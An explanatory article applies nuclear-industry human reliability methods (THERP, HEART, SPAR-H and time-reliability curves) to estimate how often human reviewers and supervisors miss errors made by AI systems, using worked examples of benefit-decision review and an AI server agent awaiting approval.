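# Human reliability analysis of people who oversee AI systems

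## What does human reliability analysis measure, and how does it apply to AI oversight?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how often they will. Engineers developed it for nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants, where a technician who leaves a valve shut can disable a safety system just as a broken pump can. Its main measure is the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion.

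The same methods can apply to people who oversee AI, such as a caseworker who approves an AI system's benefit decisions, or an engineer who watches an AI agent (a program that carries out work over many steps) and can stop it. Their job is to catch errors, and the protection they give depends on how many they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. That figure doesn't measure how good the evaluation was, which is the question HRA deals with.

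### From weapons assembly to reactor safety

HRA developed at Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. Alan Swain introduced its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962, according to *Fifty years of THERP and human reliability analysis* (Boring, 2012). *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set out the method in five steps: define the system failure of interest, list the human operations that affect it, predict an error rate for each, work out the effect on the system, and recommend changes. Swain did not present the outline as particularly new. Sandia had applied the general procedure to a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier, and reliability engineers already did much the same for hardware.

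The method needs data on human error, which Sandia kept on file cards. Rigby (1967) reproduced one of these cards in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)*. Inspectors had examined 12,587 connectors in nuclear weapons and recorded 51 errors: 19 connectors had bent pins, 12 lacked parts, 11 had external damage and 9 were badly joined. Dividing 51 by 12,587 gives an error probability of about 0.004 per connector. Rigby acknowledged that the collection filled only one small box, but argued that "inaccuracy is no bar to our efforts" because a rough prediction of human error is better than none.

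Rigby insisted that a count of errors was nearly useless without the number of opportunities for error. That number is hard to obtain for AI oversight. A reviewer's opportunities to miss an error are the wrong outputs that reach the reviewer, and an organisation's records include only the ones that somebody noticed.

Human reliability analysis moved into nuclear power with WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is and what harm would follow. Fierce criticism led the commission to disavow the study's executive summary, according to the NRC's history, and the work regained credibility only after a major reactor accident. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann,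 1980) expanded the study's treatment of human error into a draft manual with tables of error probabilities. The final edition followed in 1983.

Analysts still benchmark newer methods against THERP, as Boring notes in *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) describe one of these newer methods in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limits.

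### The steps, applied to a reviewer

Suppose, for example, that an AI system decides 1,000 applications a day and gets 2% of them, or 20, seriously wrong. Four reviewers, each with six working hours a day, split the work of checking every decision before it takes effect. Together they have 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, which leaves about 86 seconds per decision.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) has the analyst first learn the job, partly by questioning the people who do it until the analyst could do it too, and then break it into small units of behaviour. For a person reviewing an AI's decisions on applications, these units might be opening the application, reading the AI's decision, comparing it with the evidence, and approving or overriding it.

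The analyst then lists the ways each unit can go wrong. Swain and Guttmann separate errors of omission (the reviewer approves without opening the file) from errors of commission (the reviewer reads the file and misjudges it). They also list extraneous acts, steps done out of order, and actions taken at the wrong time, such as an override made after the money has gone out.

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that splits at every step into a success branch and a failure branch, and assigns a probability to each branch. The starting value comes from records of errors on the task, tables for similar tasks or expert judgement, and is given with a range. When Swain and Guttmann write 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02), 0.01 is their best estimate, and they see only about a 10% chance of a value outside the range.

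The analyst then adjusts the value for performance-shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the probability of human error. Some belong to the work, such as hours, instructions and screen layout, and others to the person, such as skill and motivation. Swain and Guttmann hold that in a well-defined job most errors stem from the work situation rather than the worker. On that view, if reviewers approve cases with little scrutiny at 86 seconds each, the analyst should examine the pace of work before examining the reviewers.

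Two more ideas from the handbook apply directly to AI review. One is dependence, which means that failure on one task can change the chance of failure on the next. In Swain and Guttmann's illustration, a technician has a 0.05 probability of miscalibrating each of two gauges if the tasks are independent, but after miscalibrating the first might have a 0.20 probability of miscalibrating the second. The other is recovery, which means anything that undoes an error before it does harm. One of their examples is a colleague who checks the technician's work.

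In AI oversight, the AI system takes the technician's role, and the analysis covers only the colleague who checks the work. Bell and Swain leave recovery until late in the procedure, and an analyst may skip it if the estimated risk is already low enough. With 20 serious errors a day, the risk is too high to skip it. Dependence is also likely from the start, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement is not checking it independently.

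The last step is to hand the results, with their assumptions, to the analysts who model the risk of the whole system.

This procedure applies to AI review better than the error probabilities do. Swain and Guttmann had not studied work with computer systems and video displays, and they extrapolated most of their probabilities from related tasks or relied on their own judgement. Bell and Swain add that most of the tabulated values concern actions that follow rules, and that there is little information on errors in interpretation and decision. A reviewer of AI decisions spends most of the day interpreting and deciding. The tables are therefore weakest for the tasks that matter most in AI oversight, but listing the steps and counting opportunities for error remain just as useful.

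### The four branches of a reviewed decision

The event tree for a single decision has four branches, because the AI is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. The table shows these branches for one day of the running case, assuming that reviewers override 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
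| AI right (980 decisions) | 882 correct decisions go out | 98 false alarms |
| AI wrong (20 decisions) | 4 misses | 16 catches |

The catch rate is the probability that the reviewer notices and stops an AI output, given that the output is wrong. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. The miss probability is one minus the catch rate, or 0.2, and is the human error probability of the review task. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects or flags a correct output, here 98 out of 980, or 0.1.

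The number of wrong decisions that get through is the number of decisions, times the AI's error rate, times the miss probability:

1,000 × 0.02 × miss probability = wrong decisions released per day

Out of 20 errors a day, a reviewer misses an average of two if the miss probability is 0.1, ten if it is 0.5, and sixteen if it is 0.8. Oversight credit is the reduction in estimated harm that a risk model attributes to the review. If every error does the same harm and every override repairs the damage, the credit at a miss probability of 0.5 is half the harm. A modeller who assumes a miss probability of 0.1 when the true value is 0.8 underestimates the number of missed errors by a factor of eight.

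The catch rate covers only wrong outputs because overall accuracy mostly reflects how reviewers treat the 980 correct ones. A team that approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time, because the AI is right 98% of the time, but all 20 errors would go out. The team in the table is right on only 89.8% of its decisions, yet it stops 16 of the errors.

The catch rate has the opposite weakness, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of how people pick out a signal from noise, addresses this by separating sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence of error the person wants before rejecting an output. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity (written d′) equals z(catch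 rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. The team in the table has a d′ of about 2.1. If its members kept the same sensitivity but became more reluctant to reject, so that their false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, their catch rate would drop from 80% to about 42%. They would reject about 10 good decisions a day instead of 98, and catch about 8 errors instead of 16.

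Swain and Guttmann knew this shift from factory inspection, where it was called inspector flinching. A safety-minded inspector of pressure vessels rejects acceptable welds close to the limit, while a production-minded one passes welds slightly below it. To compare two reviewers, or one reviewer before and after a rule change, an organisation therefore needs to know how often each wrongly rejects acceptable work and how often each wrongly passes unacceptable work.

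### What makes oversight effective

A definition of human oversight that fits this arithmetic well came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when needed. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

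Oversight credit is that reduction as it appears in a risk model. The mention of severity usefully corrects the running case, which treats all 20 errors as equally serious. A team that catches 16 trivial errors but misses the 4 ruinous ones does little good, despite its catch rate of 0.8.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that the person and AI together outperform either alone. Synergy therefore requires reviewers to limit both false alarms and misses.

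A person can also fail at oversight without misjudging anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what the system does or causes, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job. An HRA analyst could use these as a checklist for failure modes. If a reviewer spots a wrong decision but has no working way to stop it, that counts as a miss, because a catch requires both noticing and stopping. Classical HRA takes intention for granted, since Swain and Guttmann wrote only about people who mean to do the correct thing.

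### Four oversight jobs

"Human oversight" covers jobs with quite different opportunities for error. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists several forms, including approving outputs, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, and examining a result after someone has contested it. She notes that the European Union's AI Act requires only some of them. Monitoring may cover every output or only samples. It helps to distinguish four jobs when estimating error probabilities.

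In the running case, a person must approve every output before release. Each wrong output is one opportunity to miss an error, and catching it prevents the harm altogether. But reviewing 1,000 decisions a day takes all 24 reviewer-hours.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards takes far less work, but it prevents less harm because the decisions have already taken effect. If the team examines a random 100 of the day's 1,000 decisions, the sample contains two wrong ones on average. At a catch rate of 0.8, the team finds an average of 1.6 of the day's 20 wrong decisions. The organisation also learns how the system is doing and can use this to retrain or redesign it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting single outputs in real time.

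When people review only the cases that an automatic system flags, the share of errors fixed is the share the system flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food-assistance payments. In the simulation, an AI system flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they fix 64% of the detectable errors and none of the undetectable ones. The simulation covers payment errors rather than errors in AI decisions, but the same calculation would apply to a system that flags AI outputs for human review.

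The study assumes that reviewers succeed 80% of the time. If that rate falls to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target with AI-only review, compared with 24 if ordinary review of unflagged cases continues alongside it. The reviewers' workload is also hard to predict from the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

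In live supervision with takeover, a person watches an autonomous vehicle or a running agent and must step in when it goes wrong. Because there is no queue of items, opportunities for error are harder to count, and an analyst may have to estimate errors per hour of watching, a unit that Swain and Guttmann also allow. The supervisor must notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done, so a correct judgement that comes too late counts as a failure.

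## What miss rates do the standard methods predict for a reviewer?

An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can estimate it with a published method. Three widely used methods, THERP, HEART and SPAR-H, give miss probabilities of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for one plausible description of the reviewer in the running case. With 20 wrong decisions a day, between 4 and 13 would get through, depending on the method.

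Each method turns a description of the reviewer's situation into numbers. Suppose the reviewer is experienced and has written criteria to check against. A proper check takes about two minutes, but the reviewer has 86 seconds. The evidence of an error is often buried in a long file, and nobody tells the reviewer afterwards which approvals were wrong.

### THERP: a table for checkers

Of the three methods, only THERP has a table for this kind of job. The final 1983 edition of its handbook lists the probability that a checker fails to detect someone else's error. The right-hand column below applies those values to the 20 daily errors of the running case.

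| Kind of check | Miss probability | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Checking equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Taking an active part, such as making special measurements | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| A one-off check with something to alert the checker | 0.05 | 1 |
| A routine check with written materials | 0.1 | 2 |
| A routine check without written materials | 0.2 | 4 |
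| A routine check by a second checker, or by the reader in a two-person team | 0.5 | 10 |

Every value has an error factor of 5. Bell and Swain explain that the lower bound is the estimate divided by its error factor, and the upper bound is the estimate multiplied by it. The value of 0.1 for a routine check with written materials could therefore be from 0.02 to 0.5.

That row fits the reviewer best. The handbook also doubles the error probabilities of experienced staff who do step-by-step work under a heavy load, which brings the predicted miss rate to 0.2, or 4 missed errors a day. If the analyst instead decides that review is a "dynamic" task, one with continual judgement and decision, the multiplier is 5 and the predicted miss rate is 0.5, or 10 missed errors a day.

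The table gives much less credit to routine checks than to active ones, probably because of what the checker expects to find. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft describes an extreme case in which a supervisor tells an operator to reopen a valve. Operators forget a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom verify that the job was done. When the operator forgets, the supervisor wrongly believes the valve is open with a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for the chance that some side effect reveals the mistake, and includes no credit for checking.

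Swain and Guttmann then multiply 0.001 by 0.9, get 0.0009, and round it back to 0.001, which gives the supervisor no credit for catching errors. They do the same for a maintenance worker who forgets to restore a valve 5% of the time, and warn that a more generous analysis could be too optimistic and conclude that supervisors catch most of their crew's critical errors. The AI's 2% error rate is between the 0.1% and 5% rates in these examples. A reviewer who trusted the AI as much as that supervisor trusts the crew would miss 18 of the 20 errors.

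Written criteria help less if people tick them off in batches. For inspection rounds in a plant, the draft gives a miss probability of 0.01 for inspectors who tick each item right after looking at it, and 0.1 for those who look at several and then tick them all. Swain and Guttmann assume that about half of inspectors work in batches, which would put the average near 0.055. They add that some readers of the draft found even this too optimistic. These inspectors only have to notice that equipment is in the wrong state. Judging whether an application meets the rules is harder, so 0.01 is a poor forecast for AI review even when the reviewer uses the checklist properly.

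Evidence on checking in practice gives no reason to assume lower miss rates than THERP does. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed checking at a British nuclear licensee and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff relied on someone else to spot errors, and checkers were reluctant to challenge people senior to them. They also describe how a checker can miss an error after hearing from the first person what to expect. A reviewer who sees the AI's decision first is in the same position. Watson and Sides recommend that independent checkers use different sources of information from the person they are checking and work at a different time and place. They report no miss probabilities, so their findings support the direction of THERP's assumptions but don't confirm the values.

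A second reviewer would help, but less than if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Two independent reviewers who each miss 0.1 of the errors would together miss 0.01. THERP gives the second checker a miss probability of 0.5, so the pair misses 0.05. In the running case, the second reviewer would catch one more error a day and require another 24 reviewer-hours.

### HEART: a base value and its multipliers

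Jeremy Williams published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1986 as a quicker alternative. The analyst doesn't break the job into steps. Instead, the analyst picks the closest of several generic tasks, each with a base error probability, and then picks the error-producing conditions that apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of that maximum effect is present. With *m* for the maximum multiplier and *a* for the share, each condition contributes a factor:

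factor = (m − 1) × a + 1

The human error probability is the base value times all the factors.

A reviewer who handles 250 decisions a day does something close to HEART's routine, highly practised and rapid task, which has a base error probability of 0.02. Three of HEART's error-producing conditions fit this work. The shares below are illustrative judgements, and a real analysis would also set them by judgement.

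| Error-producing condition | Maximum multiplier | Share present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Poor or ambiguous feedback | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The factors multiply to 21, and 0.02 × 21 = 0.42. The reviewer would miss about 8 of the 20 errors.

Halving all three shares cuts the product to 6.65 and the miss probability to 0.13. Setting them all to 1 gives 0.02 × 440 = 8.8, which the analyst has to cap at 1 because it isn't a valid probability. HEART's multipliers suit rare errors, whose base probability is low enough to be multiplied substantially and stay below 1. A reviewer's miss probability may already be high, in which case the multipliers can push it above 1.

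The choice of generic task matters just as much. HEART describes the routine task as one that needs relatively little skill, which a caseworker might dispute. The base value is 0.09 for a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention, and 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. An analyst who chose 0.09 should leave out the time shortage, because the task description already includes haste. The other two conditions would still give a predicted miss rate of 0.63.

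Analysts of AI oversight could easily misapply one of HEART's generic tasks. It describes a person who responds correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system, and its base value is 0.00002. This value can't apply to a reviewer's miss probability, because the task assumes that the automated system interprets the situation accurately, while the miss probability concerns only the cases in which the AI is wrong. Using it in the running case with the same three conditions would predict about one missed error every four months.

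### SPAR-H: multiplying the odds

Idaho National Laboratory developed the SPAR-H method (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) for the NRC, which published it in 2005. NRC guidance sets out five steps: classify the task as diagnosis, action or both; rate the performance-shaping factors; calculate the error probability; account for dependence; and apply a minimum value.

Deciding whether the AI is right counts as diagnosis, which has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Pressing the override button counts as action, and its nominal error probability of 0.001 is too small to affect the result here. *P-203*, a training course for the NRC (Boring and Gertman, 2016), reproduces the worksheets on which analysts rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, interface design, fitness for duty and work processes.

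For the reviewer described above, three of these are worse than nominal:

- Available time is barely adequate, because 86 seconds is roughly two-thirds of the two minutes needed. The multiplier is 10.
- The task is moderately complex, because the evidence is buried in a long file. The multiplier is 2.
- The interface is poor, because it makes the evidence hard to find and doesn't return the outcomes of past decisions. The multiplier is 10.

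Together they multiply to 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is again impossible as a probability. SPAR-H has a remedy. When three or more factors have multipliers above 1, the analyst must use an adjustment formula, in which *N* is the nominal error probability and *PSF* is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = N·PSF / (N·(PSF − 1) + 1)

For the reviewer, this gives 2 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2 / 2.99, or 0.67, so the reviewer would miss about 13 of the 20 errors.

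The formula looks arbitrary but has a simple meaning. Subtracting the HEP from 1 gives the probability of success:

1 − HEP = (1 − N) / (N·(PSF − 1) + 1)

Dividing the probability of error by the probability of success cancels the denominator:

HEP / (1 − HEP) = PSF × N / (1 − N)

The left side is the odds of error after adjustment, and N / (1 − N) is the odds before it. SPAR-H therefore multiplies the odds of error by the PSF, whereas simple multiplication applies the PSF to the probability itself. In the example, the odds rise from 1:99 to 200:99, or about 2 to 1 in favour of a miss. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. The two approaches nearly agree for small probabilities, so the difference seldom matters for a well-drilled control-room action.

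The rule for when to use the formula can give a harder job a lower miss probability. If the analyst rates the complexity of the review as nominal, only two adverse factors remain, and the analyst multiplies directly to get 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, a certain miss. Moderate complexity adds a third adverse factor, which triggers the formula and lowers the estimate to 0.67. Using the formula in every case would avoid this, because it gives 0.50 with two adverse factors and 0.67 with three.

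Dependence between tasks could matter more than everything else. SPAR-H uses the same equations for it as THERP. If *P* is the error probability of a task on its own, its error probability after a failure on the previous task is (1 + 19P)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 for high dependence. The SPAR-H analyst chooses the level by considering whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether the second task has additional cues.

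A reviewer who works mainly from the AI's own summary has few additional cues. If the analyst treats the AI's wrong decision as the previous failure and rates dependence as high, the estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Under high dependence, the estimate is (1 + P)/2, which can never be less than 0.5, so even a reviewer with ample time and an excellent interface would be expected to miss at least half the errors. Bell and Swain reached a similar figure for two people in a control room, where they judged that an operator busy on the telephone would catch a colleague's errors about half the time.

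But these equations describe one human failure following another, and it is an open question whether an AI's error should count as the first. Applying them to THERP's checker table could also count the checker's trust in the work twice, since the table's values for routine checks already seem to allow for it. The 0.67 for SPAR-H therefore assumes no dependence. Experiments that measure reviewers' catch rates are needed to find out how much reviewers rely on the AI's answer.

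### Why the three answers differ

| Method | Starting value | Adjustment | Miss probability | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.1 | probability × 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| HEART | 0.02 | probability × 21 | 0.42 | 8 |
| SPAR-H | 0.01 | odds × 200 | 0.67 | 13 |

THERP has the highest starting value but gives the lowest estimate. Its starting value already includes much of the reviewer's weakness, because it assumes a checker who tends to expect sound work. HEART and SPAR-H start from a task done under reasonable conditions, and the analyst adds the weaknesses one at a time. If the analyst found nothing wrong with the working conditions, the order would reverse, with THERP predicting 2 missed errors a day, HEART 0.4 and SPAR-H 0.2.

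The predictions differ mostly because each method handles bad conditions differently. The same 86 seconds doubles the error probability in THERP, triples it in HEART with the share chosen above, and multiplies the odds by 10 in SPAR-H. The ratings also aren't independent. A poor interface makes the evidence harder to find, which makes the task more complex and leaves less time, so an analyst who rates all three may count the same problem three times.

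None of the eight SPAR-H factors covers a wrong AI answer on the reviewer's screen. The closest rating is for an interface with missing or misleading information, which has a multiplier of 50. That rating alone would raise the miss probability from 0.01 to 0.5 by direct multiplication, or to 0.34 by the odds formula.

Another nuclear method, the Electric Power Research Institute's cause-based decision tree, deals more directly with misleading information. Boring and Gertman include it in their course. One branch covers operators whose instruments don't show what the procedure says they will. The error probability is 0.003 if the procedure warns of the difference, 0.01 if there is no warning but operators have practised the situation, 0.1 if they have had only general training, and 1 if they have had no training. The values concern plant instruments, but the structure suits AI review because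 the error probability depends on whether anyone has prepared the reviewer for this particular way of being misled.

### Disagreement between analysts

Two analysts can also differ while using the same method. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) names two frequent criticisms of the field, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions that can change the results. Part of the problem is how much the analyst has to decide before calculating anything. THERP, unlike SPAR-H, requires the analyst to break the task into steps. Bell and Swain call the judgement of whether a plant matches the handbook's normal conditions "highly subjective". They say that analysts need experience with several plants to make it reliably, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of AI review teams.

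In a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, 30 British practitioners used THERP, HEART or a third technique to estimate 30 error probabilities whose true values were known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is respectable for errors that happen once in 10,000 attempts but close to useless for a reviewer, since a factor of ten either side of 0.1 runs from 0.01 to 1. A later NRC study compared predictions with the performance of real crews in a reactor simulator and found that teams applying the same method produced different estimates.

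Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, conclude that no single method is likely to suit every purpose and call for much more comparative research. They think the methods are probably more useful for finding and roughly ranking the weak points in a design than for estimating an overall failure probability. The running case supports this view. The three methods' estimates range from 4 missed errors to 13, but in all three, lack of time raises the estimate and giving reviewers longer would lower it.

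None of the three methods was calibrated on people reviewing machine output. THERP's values are mostly extrapolations from other work. Williams drew HEART's multipliers from the general literature on human performance, and the developers of SPAR-H compared its base values with those of older methods, including THERP. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP would therefore be weaker confirmation than it looks. People do apply these methods to new kinds of work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction*, part of the documentation for a software reliability tool, applies THERP to software developers' mistakes and states that this is an assumption.

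To deal with such uncertain numbers, Bell and Swain suggest running the risk model twice, once with favourable error probabilities and once with unfavourable ones. If the estimated risk barely changes, the analyst can keep the unfavourable set, but if it changes considerably, the analyst should get better data. In a model of the running case, more than three times as many wrong decisions would be released at a miss probability of 0.67 as at 0.2, so by this test the organisation needs to measure its own reviewers' miss rate.

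## How does the time available change the chance of a correct judgement?

All three methods in the previous section raise the miss probability when a reviewer is short of time, but they treat time as one adjustment among several. Nuclear analysts often start with time when operators must diagnose a fault before it does damage. They use a time-reliability correlation, a curve that gives the probability that the operators still haven't reached a correct diagnosis after a given number of minutes. A person who has to stop an AI agent before one of its actions takes effect also has a deadline.

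### THERP's curve

THERP's curve starts one minute after the operators notice that something is wrong, with a failure probability of 1. *Application of the Diagnosis Error Probability Formula Considering Shift Technical Advisor's Absence* (Choi, Kang and Jung, 2025) lists the values from 10 to 60 minutes, which Korea's standard method still uses.

| Minutes available | Probability of no correct diagnosis (median) | Range | Mean |
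|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0027 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.003 | 0.00085 |

The ranges reflect an error factor of 10, rising to 30 at 60 minutes. Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra 10 minutes cuts the probability of failure tenfold, but the next tenfold cut takes another 30 minutes. The means are higher than the medians because THERP uses a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values.

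These values are for a crew. Choi and colleagues reproduce a calculation from the THERP handbook for the period between 10 and 20 minutes, which multiplies 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.23 × 0.55 to get 0.007. The first operator fails with a probability of 0.1. The other three figures come from the dependence equations in the previous section. For a colleague who would also fail with a probability of 0.1 when working alone, those equations give 0.55 under high dependence and 0.23 under moderate dependence. By this arithmetic, a supervisor working alone would fail with a probability of 0.1 at 20 minutes, ten times the value on the curve.

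The numbers came from expert judgement, and nobody fitted the curve to a body of measured diagnosis times. Jung and Lee (2019), in *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room*, write that some simulator data guided the experts. Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, call the timing estimates "highly speculative" and say there is no data behind them.

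### Time as a multiple of the time needed

THERP's curve is the same whether a diagnosis normally takes one minute or an hour. The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic drafted for the Electric Power Research Institute in 1984, corrects this by dividing the time available, *t*, by the median time that crews need, *T½*. The probability that a crew has not responded by time *t* is:

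P = exp{ −[ (t/T½ − C) / A ]^B }

If t/T½ is below C, the probability is 1. The constants depend on whether the behaviour is skill-based (practised and almost automatic), rule-based (following a known procedure) or knowledge-based (working out an unfamiliar problem).

| Behaviour | A | B | C | P at twice the median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
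| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

All three sets of constants give 0.5 when *t* equals *T½*, as they should if *T½* is the median. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's *Three Mile Island Unit 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1987) lists the constants as "interim".

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. Before it deletes anything, it posts an alert and waits 86 seconds, which is also the time a reviewer has for each decision in the running case. A supervisor checks the deletion against a written policy, so the task is rule-based. In trials, half of the supervisors recognise a wrong deletion within 43 seconds. Then t/T½ is 2, the bracket is (2 − 0.6)/0.601 = 2.33, and 2.33 to the power 0.9 is 2.14. The probability that the supervisor is too late is exp(−2.14), or 0.12.

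Performance-shaping factors enter by stretching or shrinking the median time. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, give the formula:

T½ = nominal T½ × (1 + k₁)(1 + k₂)(1 + k₃)

Here k₁ is for experience (from −0.22 for advanced to 0.44 for insufficient), k₂ for stress (0.44 in a serious emergency) and k₃ for the interface (from −0.22 for excellent to 0.92 for extremely poor). If the server supervisor has a poor interface, k₃ is 0.78, which raises the median time from 43 to 77 seconds and the probability of being too late from 0.12 to 0.41. The listed k₂ of −0.28 for very low stress with a vigilance problem looks like a misprint, because it would make a bored operator faster.

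The Electric Power Research Institute tested and revised the model with its Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE), which observed crews at eight plants during the 1980s. The revised version, HCR/ORE, replaces the three curves with a lognormal distribution of response times:

P = 1 − Φ( ln(t/T½) / σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how much crews vary around the median. Boring and colleagues reproduce the average values of σ from the experiments. In pressurised-water reactors, σ was 0.57 when crews responded to an alarm or a changed reading, and 0.77 when they had to act before some quantity reached a critical level. For the server supervisor with a good interface, these values give probabilities of 0.11 and 0.18.

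How long the agent should wait depends heavily on the spread of response times. To reduce the probability that the supervisor is too late to 1%, the agent must wait 3.8 times the median if σ is 0.57, and 6 times the median if σ is 0.77. With the same median in both cases, these waits are 162 and 258 seconds.

Kancev and Hausherr took 25 operator actions from the risk model of a Swiss plant and replaced THERP's diagnosis curve, which uses the minutes available, with HCR/ORE, which divides the time available by the median response time. The error probability rose from 0.0045 to 0.053 for an action with a median response time of 111 minutes, and fell from 0.014 to 0.0034 for one with a median of 1.2 minutes. The plant's estimated frequency of core damage fell by about a third. The comparison can't show which set of numbers is right, but only HCR/ORE accounts for how long each diagnosis normally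 takes.

Kancev and Hausherr note that the simulator data behind HCR/ORE's distributions are not public, so outsiders can't check them. Reer and Sträter, in *Evaluation of New Developments in Cognitive Error Modeling and Quantification* (1996), judged HCR/ORE a partial improvement on THERP and HCR that still lagged behind research on human cognition. The lognormal shape is also only an approximation. In *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance in Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (2024), Park, Boring and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted the times of some small control-room tasks and other distributions fitted the rest.

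### Time needed against time available

Both versions of HCR are special cases of a simpler statement: a person is too late when the time needed exceeds the time available.

P(too late) = P(time needed > time available)

The time available can vary as well as the time needed, for instance if the server agent waits until its next free slot instead of a fixed 86 seconds. If both times are lognormal and independent, the same formula works with the two medians and a combined spread of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). With a median wait of 86 seconds and a σ of 0.5 for the wait, the combined spread is 0.76, and the supervisor's probability of being too late rises from 0.11 to 0.18. It rises even though the average wait is slightly longer than before, because short waits cause more late judgements than long waits prevent. The NRC's IDHEAS method for plants at power also includes a model for uncertainty in time.

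To use this calculation, an organisation needs a distribution of the times its own supervisors take. It can get one by timing them in simulated incidents, as researchers have done with supervisors of an autonomous ferry.

### A curve from Korean simulators

Korean engineers had used THERP's curve for the country's first reactor of a new type, which has a fully digital control room. The curve was American, 40 years old and designed for analogue panels, so there was doubt about whether it still applied. Jung and Lee therefore built a new curve for nuclear crews from routine training sessions on a full-scale simulator. Twelve crews worked through eight scenarios containing 18 abnormal or emergency events, which gave 125 diagnosis times.

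To construct the curve, the analyst sorts the crews' *n* times from shortest to longest and estimates the probability that a crew needs longer than the *i*-th time as 1 − i/(n + 1). If four crews took 3, 5, 6 and 9 minutes, the curve would pass through 0.8 at 3 minutes, 0.6 at 5, 0.4 at 6 and 0.2 at 9.

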